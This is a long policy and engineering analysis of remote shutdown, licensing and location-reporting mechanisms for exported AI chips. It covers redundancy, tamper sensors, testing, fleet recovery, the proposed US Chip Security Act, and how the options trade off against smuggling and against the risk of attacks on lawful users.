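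Chipmakers already sell GPUs with some faulty cores switched off, and could do the same with a core that has a failed block. A Blackwell chip has 192 large cores. If 10,000 blocks were spread evenly among them, each core would have about 52, and switching off one core would reduce the chip's capacity by about 0.5%. However, an attacker might be able to free one core by defeating only its 52 or so blocks, whereas in the original design an attacker who had defeated 9,000 blocks would still have a useless chip. Putting some blocks on the data routes that all the cores share would restore that protection, but a fault in one of those blocks would again stop the whole chip.

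Voting avoids both problems but takes more space. Suppose three blocks control each function, and the function halts only if two of them agree. With 10,000 such groups, independent faults would stop a given chip about once in 30 million years. The 30,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100. An attacker would probably target the simple circuits that count the votes rather than the blocks, but would still have to defeat 10,000 of them. A spare block that takes over from a failed one needs a similar circuit to switch between them.

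Voting is probably the best of these options, because chip area is fairly cheap and an attacker would still have to alter thousands of circuits. Voting wouldn't help if one electrical disturbance set off all three blocks in a group. Placing the blocks far apart would reduce that risk, but the longer wires would give an attacker more to tamper with.

### Tamper sensors that react to the wrong thing

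An enclosure can detect a break-in by measuring a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and other sensors can detect changes in temperature, voltage or radiation. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) builds on a method that monitors a whole server with radio waves, which change when somebody disturbs its contents. An attacker could transmit signals to hide the tampering, so the paper's design varies the radio environment unpredictably. A saboteur might instead transmit signals that make an untouched server seem disturbed.

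Random noise alone strictly limits how small a disturbance these sensors can detect. Some attacks require a response within about a millisecond, and a sensor that takes a reading every millisecond takes about 32 billion a year. To keep false alarms below one a year per thousand chips, each reading must have no more than about a 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> chance of a false alarm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the alarm threshold has to be 7.5 standard deviations from the usual reading. Requiring two abnormal readings in a row would lower the threshold to about 5.1 standard deviations, so the sensor could detect smaller disturbances but would respond one millisecond later.

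Slow changes are harder to handle because they affect many readings in a row. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) warns that a GPU's heat may change the sensors' calibration. It makes a tolerable false-alarm rate a design goal but leaves the actual rate to later testing.

The battery is another possible cause of false shutdowns. The sensors need a battery to keep working while the chip is unplugged. In the 2024 design, losing battery power sets off the tamper response, because otherwise a smuggler could wait for the battery to run out. But batteries of the same age may fail around the same time, so a data centre that bought all its chips together could lose many of them within a few months. Operators would need an early warning and a way to replace the battery without opening the enclosure.

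One alternative is to derive the chip's key from the electrical properties of its enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes those properties, so the chip can no longer reproduce the key. This design needs no battery, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

A saboteur would set off the tamper sensors on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response with a remote command. But the sensors still react to their surroundings, and data centres manage cooling and power through networked systems. An intruder in those systems might be able to change the temperature or voltage in many enclosures at once, so a chip should not destroy itself because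 of temperature or voltage alone.

### Destroying the chip or locking it

A tamper response can destroy the chip or lock it until someone inspects it. The 2024 *Interim Report* assumed that tampering would permanently disable the chip. By 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* had made erasing the chip's secrets the standard response and permanently disabling the chip optional.

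False alarms are much more expensive if they destroy chips than if they lock them, because locked chips can return to work after an inspection. If each chip costs $30,000 and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 of them a year, worth $3 million, which it could probably afford. But if one event set off 10,000 enclosures, the operator would lose $300 million worth of chips and might wait months for replacements.

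A lock is weaker against a smuggler, who still has an intact chip and plenty of time to attack it. The unlocking procedure is also a target, because a corrupt repair centre could restore smuggled chips. Unlocking should therefore require a physical inspection and approval from more than one organisation.

Erasing a chip's secrets stops it only if it needs them to run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests encrypting the firmware with a key that tampering would destroy. But a single leaked copy of the unencrypted firmware might let an attacker get every such chip working again. Permanently damaging the chip would prevent this. Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes a small-scale example, a test chip from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell that can destroy the circuit that generates its own key.

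For most chips, a graduated response is probably better. The chip could pause and alert the operator if it detects an unusual temperature, but erase its keys if its mesh is broken. It should also lock after repeated pauses, or an attacker could use them to learn how the sensors behave. The manufacturer could reserve permanent destruction for chips that a state might openly try to unlock.

### Chips that are compromised before delivery

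Someone who alters the design or the manufacturing process can defeat the mechanism without opening a finished chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state could also sabotage the chips this way. A hidden circuit might stop the chips at a set time or on a signal, or introduce small errors that slowly ruin the owner's work.

How many sampled chips inspectors would have to take apart depends on how many an attacker has altered. If the attacker has altered a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors examine *n*, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

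1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an attacker altered 10,000 chips out of a million, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. Examination destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each this would cost $9 million. An attacker might instead alter only the 1,000 chips going to one customer, and a sample of 300 from the whole million would then have a 26% chance of including one. A large buyer should therefore also sample its own deliveries, where a single chip might be enough because all of them would be altered.

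The inspectors still have to recognise the alteration, which may be tiny compared with the billions of transistors around it. A small guarantee processor with a published design would be much easier to check than an entire GPU. Inspection also can't reveal a weakness in the approved design. For example, a state that helped design the enclosure could make it vulnerable to a particular attack, and every chip would still match the plans.

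Many newer processors combine several smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), most security proposals for these processors put the root of trust in a single chiplet, which an untrustworthy manufacturer could compromise. The paper recommends security monitors that are physically separate from the connections between the chiplets.

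FlexHEG could use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree. A single compromised processor could then neither unlock the chip nor shut it down. If the chip instead halted at any disagreement, one compromised processor could shut it down.

Adding a guarantee processor after manufacture gives smugglers another chance to steal the AI chips, before anyone fits the processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip works only with its own guarantee processor. If that processor failed, the owner couldn't simply fit another one. The manufacturer would need a secure way to pair the chip with a replacement, or the failure of a cheap part could permanently disable an expensive GPU.

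## Testing the mechanism and recovering from a wrong shutdown

Operators soon notice a chip that stops when it shouldn't, but a chip that can no longer stop looks just like a healthy one. A circuit may have broken, or an update may have accidentally disabled the check. Because real shutdown orders should be rare, the fault could go unnoticed for years, until the issuer sends an order and the chip keeps running.

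Licences have the same problem. Renewing a licence every day shows that a chip can accept one, but not that it would stop without one.

### How often to test

Safety engineers look for hidden failures with proof tests, in which they deliberately operate a safety system to see whether it works. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of a hidden failure keeps growing until a test reveals it. The standard approximation is

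average chance of failure on demand = λ*T*/2,

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and *T* is the time between tests. The division by two is there because a failure can happen at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose each chip's shutdown mechanism has 0.02 hidden failures a year. With yearly tests, the average chance that the chip fails to shut down when ordered is 0.02 × 1/2, or 1%. With monthly tests, it is about 0.08%. If nobody tests the chip during a five-year life, the average is about 5%, and the chance is almost 10% by the end. Multiplying the failure rate by half the time between tests is an approximation that works when the result is small, repairs are quick and real shutdown orders are much rarer than tests.

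If an issuer ordered 100,000 of these chips to stop, about 1,000 would keep running if they were tested yearly, and about 83 if they were tested monthly. But each test could leave a chip unable to restart. If that happened once in 10,000 tests, yearly testing would disable ten chips a year and monthly testing would disable 120.

Frequent tests of part of the mechanism can reduce its chance of failure only so far. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses illustrative figures for an emergency valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and that engineers can test fully only once every four years. The valve's average chance of failing when needed is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests couldn't get it below 1.4%, because they would still miss the failures that only a full test can find.

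The equivalent for a chip is a test message that the chip authenticates but that doesn't make it stop, so the message doesn't test the circuit that does the stopping. If that circuit accounts for half of the 0.02 failures a year and nobody tests it for five years, the chance that the chip fails to stop when ordered to averages at least 2.5% over that period, however often the issuer sends test messages.

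Petrie's embedded blocks are particularly hard to test. If a chip with 10,000 blocks stops when its licence runs out, at least one block works, but the other 9,999 might not, so testers need to read the state of each block separately. An attacker could use the same readings to see which blocks they had disabled, so the manufacturer may want to make the readings available only on special test chips. A tamper response that blows fuses can be tested only on samples, because the test destroys the chip.

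### Testing without stopping production

Testing many similar chips reveals problems much sooner than testing one repeatedly. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of a component that would go about 56 years between hidden failures. A site with 25 of them could expect to find a failure about every two years.

If 300 randomly chosen chips all stop when told to, the issuer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet would fail to stop. Showing that fewer than 0.1% would fail takes about 3,000 chips. The issuer should choose the sample, because an owner who had tampered with some chips would offer the others. The sample should include every production batch and firmware version.

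Operators can test the remaining chips during maintenance. In Petrie's 2025 design, chips start with no allowance, so operators can test them at every restart. The operator can give a chip a small job before its licence arrives and check that the job does not run.

An issuer can also send test orders in stages, for example to ten chips, then 100, then 1,000, and check that each group restarts before continuing. A fault that prevented chips from restarting would then disable ten of them instead of the whole fleet. Real orders are harder to stage, because a hostile owner who saw the first group stop could disconnect the rest.

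Test orders should use the same keys and people as real orders, or the issuer may discover during an emergency that a key holder's device no longer works. But frequent tests would mean repeatedly bringing out keys that are safer offline. The key holders could therefore meet once or twice a year to sign a batch of test orders, each valid for one named chip on one date.

A brief slowdown is less disruptive than a full stop. Ma and Forzani's simulated throttling circuits took full effect in well under a millisecond, so a one-second test would be long enough. A chip that ran at half speed for one second a day would lose about 0.0006% of its output. Most of the non-AI programs they simulated slowed much less than the language-model calculations, so the test might barely affect other work on the chip. A slowdown is only a partial test, because a chip that can slow down may not be able to stop.

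These tests find accidental faults in chips whose owners cooperate. An owner who had disabled the throttling circuit could recognise the test order and slow the job down in software.

### Why failure rates don't measure resistance to attack

A chip could pass every monthly test and have a calculated 0.08% chance of failure, even if an attacker had a method that unlocked it every time. This is because the tests only cover the chip's responses to messages the testers send, and the attacker would send something else.

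*If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) points out that reliability calculations assume independent, random failures and honest users. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop similarly noted that random failures have a fairly constant likelihood, while the likelihood of a deliberate attack varies and is hard to quantify. The industrial safety standard IEC 61511 has required a separate security risk assessment since 2016, according to Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026).

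For an AI chip, that assessment should include attack testing by people who don't work for the manufacturer, because they may find weaknesses in protections the manufacturer recommends. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so often that data in neighbouring cells changes. In 2025, Nvidia advised worried GPU owners to turn on memory error correction. A year later, four University of Toronto researchers defeated that protection on four Nvidia workstation cards and gained full control of the host computer (The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*).

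Testers should try both to run a chip without permission and to stop one from outside. They should report how much time and money the first success took, and how much it takes to repeat it on another chip. Failure shows only that one team couldn't do it with the time and money it had. StJohn-Green recommends reassessing security continuously rather than on a fixed schedule, so a new type of attack should lead to new tests even if the chip passed its last ones a month ago.

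An open design makes the mechanism easier to test. Nvidia publishes only general descriptions of some of the security processors in its GPUs, so researchers have had to work out for themselves what those processors do. Publishing a design also helps attackers, but a state could probably extract the firmware anyway, so secrecy may hinder independent researchers more than it hinders the most dangerous attackers.

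Formal verification means proving mathematically that code or a circuit has a certain property for every possible input. Ordinary testing can't do this. The 64-byte trigger in Forzani's shutdown circuit has 2<sup>512</sup> possible values, far too many to try. For a licensing mechanism, the designer should prove at least the following:

- A message without a valid signature never adds to the allowance.
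- A chip with some allowance left never stops unless it receives a valid order or detects tampering.
- A valid message can bring the chip back from any locked state, apart from permanent destruction.

A correct proof covers only the properties that someone specified. A designer who thinks only about smugglers might prove the first property and forget the other two, which protect lawful users. A proof also assumes that the circuit behaves as designed, which may not be true while an attacker is disturbing its voltage.

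### Restarting a million chips

Suppose a faulty update makes every chip restart at the same time. With the million chips assumed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each with 1,000 blocks that receive two licences a day, the issuer normally signs about 23,000 licences a second. After the restart, all one billion blocks need a new licence before the chips can work. An issuer that can sign only 23,000 licences a second would need about 12 hours, because that rate is just enough to serve every block twice a day.

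A single data centre might also wait 12 hours for its licences, because routine renewals for all the other chips would use the rest of the issuer's capacity. If the issuer postponed those renewals, it could license a site with 10,000 chips in about seven minutes.

The order in which the issuer answers requests strongly affects how soon chips return to work, because a chip can't work until all 1,000 of its blocks have licences. If the issuer answered requests from individual blocks at random, the first chip would probably return to work about ten minutes before the end of the 12 hours, and half the chips would still be waiting 30 seconds before the end. If it finished one chip before starting the next, 23 chips would return to work every second, and half would be running after six hours.

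Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates, has prepared for a similar emergency. *Preparing to Issue 200 Million Certificates in 24 Hours* (Aas, 2021) calculated that replacing all of Let's Encrypt's certificates would take 600 million signatures. One pair of its HSMs could make about 20,000 signatures a second, enough to license Petrie's million chips in about 14 hours.

Signing is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Let's Encrypt also had to install faster database servers and a faster internal network, and the chip issuer would have far more requests to look up and record. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt was issuing over 340,000 certificates an hour in January 2025, or about 94 a second. The chip issuer would normally issue almost 250 times as many licences a second.

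Aas planned for having only one data centre online and for losing time while people decided what to do. After a break-in, a chip issuer would have to make sure the intruder was gone before the 12 hours could start. An attacker could also flood the issuer with false requests, as happened during Viasat's recovery. The blocks in Petrie's main design hold no secret they could use to sign a request, so the issuer should accept requests only through operators' authenticated accounts or with a signature from elsewhere on the chip.

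There are several ways to shorten the wait, but each has a cost in security.

| Shortcut | Benefit | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build ten times the signing capacity | Reduces 12 hours to 72 minutes | An intruder could sign ten times as fast |
| Sign one list containing all of a chip's nonces | Reduces signing time to 43 seconds | Each block needs extra circuitry to check the list, and a flaw there could unlock every block |
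| Postpone renewals for chips that are still working | Helps if only some chips have stopped | Working chips have less allowance left if another outage follows |
| Serve hospitals and other essential users first | Restores them within minutes | Other owners may lie about what their chips do |
| Issue short licences without the usual checks | Avoids delays from checking records and locations | Smuggled chips get licences too, so smugglers gain from causing an outage |
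| Store signed emergency licences at each site | Works even if the issuer is offline | Someone could steal them, and the blocks must use predictable counters |
| Save the allowance through a restart | Avoids the need for new licences | An owner might restore an old copy with more allowance |

Signing one list per chip is probably the best of these options. It would cut the number of signatures a thousandfold, both day to day and in an emergency, without requiring the issuer to trust anyone new. The issuer will be tempted to skip the usual checks when thousands of customers are waiting, so it should decide beforehand who can authorise that and how long licences issued without them would last.

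### Repairing damaged firmware

A new licence won't help if damaged firmware can't deliver it to the blocks. Operators should repair the firmware first, because the repair will usually require a restart, which would erase any nonces and allowance the chip already had.

The main US guidance is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193), which the standards agency NIST released in final form in 2018. Under the 2017 draft, an attack that corrupts a device's working firmware must not make recovery impossible. NIST advises protecting the recovery code and a clean copy of the firmware separately from the version in use. It also recommends supporting recovery over a network and from a local copy, which works without one. Automatic recovery can be faster after a mass attack, but manual recovery lets administrators investigate first.

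One of NIST's recovery options would be dangerous on an AI chip. If normal recovery fails, a device may accept firmware without the usual authentication as long as someone proves they are physically present, for example by pressing a button. This protects against remote attackers but not against a smuggler who has the chip. An AI chip should therefore require a valid signature even when someone is physically present. A button could still help as an extra requirement by stopping a remote intruder from starting a recovery on thousands of chips.

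Restoring an old version can also restore the flaw that the attacker used. NIST warns that this may lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. But after a faulty update, the previous version may be the only one that works. The manufacturer could keep a signed list of earlier versions that are still safe to install, and the chip would need to reject outdated copies of that list.

Revoking a stolen signing key can also make a chip reject its own backup firmware. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* warns that the backup may carry a signature from a key that the system has since revoked. The manufacturer should replace the backup with a newly signed copy before revoking the old key, or make sure the chip can obtain one afterwards.

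Recovery can also destroy evidence. NIST recommends keeping a copy of the attacked firmware where practical. The chip should save the order that stopped it, or a record of its failed licence checks, so that investigators can tell whether the cause was a stolen key or a broken cable.

### What a reviewer should see demonstrated

1. Randomly selected chips from every batch stop when they should and restart afterwards. The results cover each security block separately.
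2. Chips reject forged, replayed and misaddressed messages and keep working normally while they do so.
3. The designer gives a hidden-failure rate, a test interval and a list of the parts that routine tests don't reach.
4. Independent testers with full design documents have tried both to unlock chips and to stop them, and have reported the cost per chip.
5. Formal proofs cover the signature check, the allowance and the way out of every locked state, and state their assumptions.
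6. A chip with corrupted firmware recovers while disconnected from the network, and refuses a version with a known flaw.
7. The issuer handles a simulated restart of the whole fleet within its stated time, with one of its data centres offline and false requests arriving.
8. In an unannounced drill, staff reverse a false shutdown on a group of real chips, including getting the necessary approvals and signatures.

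## Deciding whether AI chips should have remote shutdown at all

A mechanism could pass all eight of those tests and still not be worth building. Every remote shutdown feature gives attackers a new target, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify that risk. The US Congress is close to adopting a compromise that would require exported AI chips to have a way to show their location, but not an off-switch.

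### What the Chip Security Act would require

Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Its supporters then set out to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

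Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to this on 3 December 2026, and was the last leader whose consent was needed. The negotiators had made only minimal changes to the Act but hadn't yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June, would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism needn't be in the chip. Companies could rely on regular on-site audits, written confirmation from a trusted firm that has kept continuous control of the chips, or timed checks by a landmark server. The rule would cover only data centre chips outside the United States, and the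 Secretary could vary the requirements by region and company. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031.

If a check couldn't confirm that a chip was still in an approved country, the Secretary's rule could require someone to notify the Commerce Department, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The chip would keep working, so an attacker who blocked the checks would cause many notifications but no outage.

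The amendment also says that nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means restricting what a chip can do outside a permitted area.) Congress would not be ordering a kill switch, but it would not be prohibiting the Secretary from requiring one either. Another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged. A later administration might therefore argue that it could require remote shutdown under this law or an older one. Supporters nonetheless describe the shutdown clause as a ban, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches.

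The Secretary would have to study possible improvements within two years of enactment, and annually for the next three years. The studies must consider whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities and what it would cost to tamper with chips or get round the method at scale. Asking about scale is sensible, because one shared flaw could unlock every chip. But the timing is poor, because the first of these studies could arrive a year after the basic mechanism became compulsory, and the initial report, due after 210 days, doesn't have to cover either subject.

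### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Act would help the US find diverted chips but not disable them, as Infobae points out. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed computer chips as a physicist, co-sponsors the Act and wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting.

He has told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce stricter legislation in the new year. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and each chip would have to pass a licence check before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

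That outline leaves open the choices that matter most for security. If a chip had to contact the issuer every time it started, a network outage would not affect running chips, but any that restarted during it would stay off. If the chip only checked for a stored licence with no expiry date, an outage would do no harm, but a smuggler who bought a licensed chip through a shell company could use it forever. Only a licence that expires would stop that chip, though expiry can also cause trouble for lawful owners. A law that left these details to regulators could lead to anything from a one-off activation to a daily renewal.

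### The danger to hospitals and other lawful users

In its August 2025 statement, Nvidia called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It pointed out that hospital CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its GPUs. It also compared a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A dealership called Texas Auto Center did have a very similar remote control, and a laid-off employee allegedly used it against more than 100 customers.

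The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, warns that shutting down chips in health care or critical infrastructure could put lives at risk if the systems around them had no backup. It was writing about the original 2025 bill, whose Senate version required officials to study ways of modifying how illicitly acquired chips function. Huizenga's June text doesn't include that requirement.

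Part of this objection comes from treating all GPUs alike. A shutdown rule could use the Act's definition, which excludes chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. The rule would then probably not apply to the GPU inside a scanner. However, a hospital may send its scans to an AI model running in a data centre, and would lose that service if the data centre's chips stopped. The hospital needs a fallback anyway, since cloud services fail for many reasons, but a fallback that runs on the same kind of chip could fail at the same time.

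Nvidia's firmware-signing key is already close to being a single point of failure, but that is a poor reason to create another by adding a shutdown key. Requiring several parties to sign each shutdown order, capping the number of shutdowns per day and using separate keys for separate batches of chips would limit what a thief could do, but wouldn't eliminate the danger. Nobody has yet tried these measures together on a fleet of AI chips.

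In purely financial terms, the risk may be tolerable. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attack stops a million chips for ten days, and that an hour's work by one chip is worth $2. The attack would cost

1,000,000 × 240 hours × $2 = $480 million,

so the expected loss is $4.8 million a year, or $4.80 per chip. That is within the range Avellar and Grunewald gave for running landmark servers. Both inputs are invented, and the average leaves out the worst part. An accident happens at a random time, but a hostile state could wait for a war or an epidemic, when losing the chips would do far more harm than their rental price suggests.

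A chip that only reports doesn't carry this risk, as long as a failed report never stops it. Reporting software can still have flaws that let an intruder into the host computer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also warns that an attacker who broke into the system might learn where governments and armed forces keep their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. That is hard to reconcile with the June amendment, which lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip covered by the Act. Such a record would be valuable to attackers, and the government could reduce the risk by storing only the country where each chip is located.

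### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Nvidia is a member, but Foster says that when he discussed the Act's tracking measures with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the exchange, so the account rests on Foster's word. Nvidia's decision on 30 November to make some foreign cloud providers use Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

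Infeasibility is no longer a serious objection to reporting, but the objection that it is untested still has some force. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects timing checks to locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres), but in a demonstration described by Kellerman in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, a start-up located an Nvidia H100 only to within 500 kilometres. That would often be enough to identify the country, but not near a border. The demonstration also didn't test whether the method works when someone tries to deceive the server, as a smuggler would.

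Supporters of location checks complain that the industry's position is circular, because trade associations want proof that the checks work at global scale before anyone deploys them. The complaint is fair when applied to reporting, because companies can introduce it gradually and withdraw it if it fails.

The association's words apply much better to remote shutdown. Researchers have simulated throttling circuits and put a kill switch into open GPU designs, but no AI chip on sale has a shutdown mechanism that outsiders have tried to break. Nothing Foster reports suggests that Nvidia thinks it could build one that a determined owner couldn't remove. A government could test such a mechanism without a mandate by paying for a few thousand modified chips, running them in its own data centres, and hiring one team to try to unlock them and another to try to shut them down from outside.

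### Depending on the United States

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia alone has between 70% and 95% of the market. If those chips had an off-switch, the US government could plausibly order the companies to use it in wartime. Kellerman says that the ability to track chips and disable them remotely would transfer enormous power to one country.

He compares it to rumours that the F-35, an American fighter jet flown by many allies, contains a secret kill switch. The jet has no such switch, but it needs maintenance, software updates and targeting data that the US can cut off. Buyers of American chips already depend on the US for new chips and firmware updates. An off-switch would also give the US power over chips that buyers had already installed and paid for.

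At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied having any backdoors. Within days, White House official Michael Kratsios confirmed that the US was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). China has an interest in promoting its own chips, so its suspicion isn't evidence that a backdoor exists. But Nvidia couldn't easily prove that there wasn't one, and it couldn't have denied having one if a law had required remote shutdown.

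If American chips had remote shutdown, foreign buyers might avoid them. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He fears the same for AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent deserves serious attention, but the Huawei figure is weaker evidence. It covers sales inside China, where export controls already restrict American competitors, so it doesn't show what a buyer in Brazil or Germany would do.

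Six companies that support the Act predict the opposite. They told congressional leaders that better verification would lead to faster export approvals and more sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This could be true for buyers who otherwise couldn't get chips. The Standard reports that on 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on advanced chip exports to Malaysia and some of its neighbours. A Malaysian company might well accept a chip that needs a weekly licence if the alternative is no chip, but a German company that can already buy the same chip without conditions would have no reason to.

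The fear of dependence also applies to reporting, but less strongly, because knowing where a company's chips are doesn't let a government switch them off. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a tracking mandate would look like deeper American control over AI technology.

A rule that lets any one of several states renew licences, such as the 1-of-5 rule, would answer much of the objection to shutdown. But each of those states could also keep smuggled chips running, so the rule suits a treaty between rivals better than an export control aimed at one of them.

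### What shutdown would add to reporting

One argument for remote shutdown is that it could disable chips that have already been smuggled abroad. Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A location report may show where a chip is in China, but American inspectors can't go there to retrieve it.

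An expiring licence could stop a chip from working after it has been smuggled. If licences lasted seven days and the smuggling took 90 days to discover, the chip could run for at most 97 days, about 5% of a five-year working life. Buyers who expected this would pay much less for smuggled chips, which might prevent some of the smuggling.

How much licences add to reporting depends on how easily smugglers can replace an exposed shell company. Suppose a smuggler buys 1,000 chips a month through a shell company, and location reports expose it after three months. If the seller then refuses its orders, the smuggler gets 3,000 chips that year instead of 12,000, so reporting alone prevents most of the smuggling. But if the smuggler sets up a new shell company every three months, reporting alone doesn't reduce the total. With licences, the smuggler would never have many more than 3,000 chips working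 at once, because each batch would stop working within a week of being discovered. A new shell company costs only a few thousand dollars, which is a strong argument for licences.

The size of the benefit is disputed. According to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that the chip diversion uncovered by authorities and the media was "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already has. But figures cited by Kellerman imply that smuggled chips made up about 10% of China's capacity for training AI models and 6% of its capacity for running them, with high-end estimates of 40% and 30%. If the central figures are right, disabling every smuggled chip would have slowed Chinese AI development but not come close to stopping it. Huawei has expanded since, so the smuggled share may now be smaller.

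Some routes to computing power would remain open whatever mechanisms American chips contained. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and an off-switch in Nvidia's products wouldn't affect them. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. These chips would pass a location check because they are where they should be, and a licence issuer could refuse to license them only if it knew who was renting them.

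A mechanism built into new chips would not affect chips made without one. Chips with built-in mechanisms would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones, so a decision to start now would do little about smuggling before about 2030. Supporters can reasonably reply that this is a reason to begin the engineering early, even if governments decide later whether to use the mechanism.

### Comparing the options

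The damage an attack can do depends heavily on which mechanism a chip has. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 chips around the clock, and one chip idle for one day counts as one lost chip-day. Suppose also that restoring normal service takes ten days after an attack on licences or shutdown orders.

| Option | Attack on the lawful operator | Chip-days lost | What the owner of a diverted chip can do |
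|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Block the reports | None | Keep using it |
| Seven-day licences, renewed daily | Block renewals | 35,000 | Run it for up to seven days after the last renewal |
| The same licences, with a week at half speed after expiry | Block renewals | 17,500 | The same, plus the half-speed week |
| Shutdown orders without a cap | Steal the signing key | 100,000 | Disconnect it and keep using it |
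| Shutdown orders capped at 1,000 chips a day | Misuse the signing system for three days | 27,000 | Disconnect it and keep using it |
| Halt system run by the data centre | Take over the system for one day | 10,000 | Remove the system |

These figures measure the harm a successful attack would do, not its likelihood. Cutting one site's connection is much easier than stealing keys from a quorum, so an operator might face a blockade far more often than a forged order. But a blockade gives the operator six days' warning, while a forged order may give none. The number of victims also differs, since a thief with an uncapped shutdown key could stop every chip that accepts it, while an intruder in one company's halt system could stop only that company's work.

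Reporting is the best choice for most exports today. Companies can introduce it through software, and an attack on it wouldn't stop anyone's work. It depends on owners having something to lose, such as their next shipment, and on somebody investigating when reports go missing. If there are too few investigators, or smugglers can replace their shell companies faster than anyone exposes them, reporting will mainly produce a record of where the chips went.

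Licences are worth their extra risk when chips may end up beyond the reach of inspectors and the hardware can resist an owner who has years to attack it. No AI chip on sale has been shown to resist such an owner. If one can, governments should begin by requiring licences on exports to high-risk destinations, because buyers there may have no better offer and an attack on the licence issuer wouldn't affect hospitals elsewhere. The issuer would also need to be able to keep signing licences during an attack, or to extend them quickly if it couldn't.

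A slowdown after expiry halves the operator's losses in this example but gives a smuggler three and a half more full-speed days of use. That trade-off is good if the smuggler was going to have the chip for 97 days anyway. It is worse in an emergency, when a government wants a dangerous training run to stop at once and even half speed may be too fast.

Shutdown orders are the worst option against smugglers. They expose lawful users to a sudden mass shutdown, and a smuggler can avoid them by pulling out a cable. Shutdown orders could make sense under a treaty that put inspectors in each data centre to guard the connection. Even then, it might work just as well for the inspectors to order the staff to stop the work and watch them do it.

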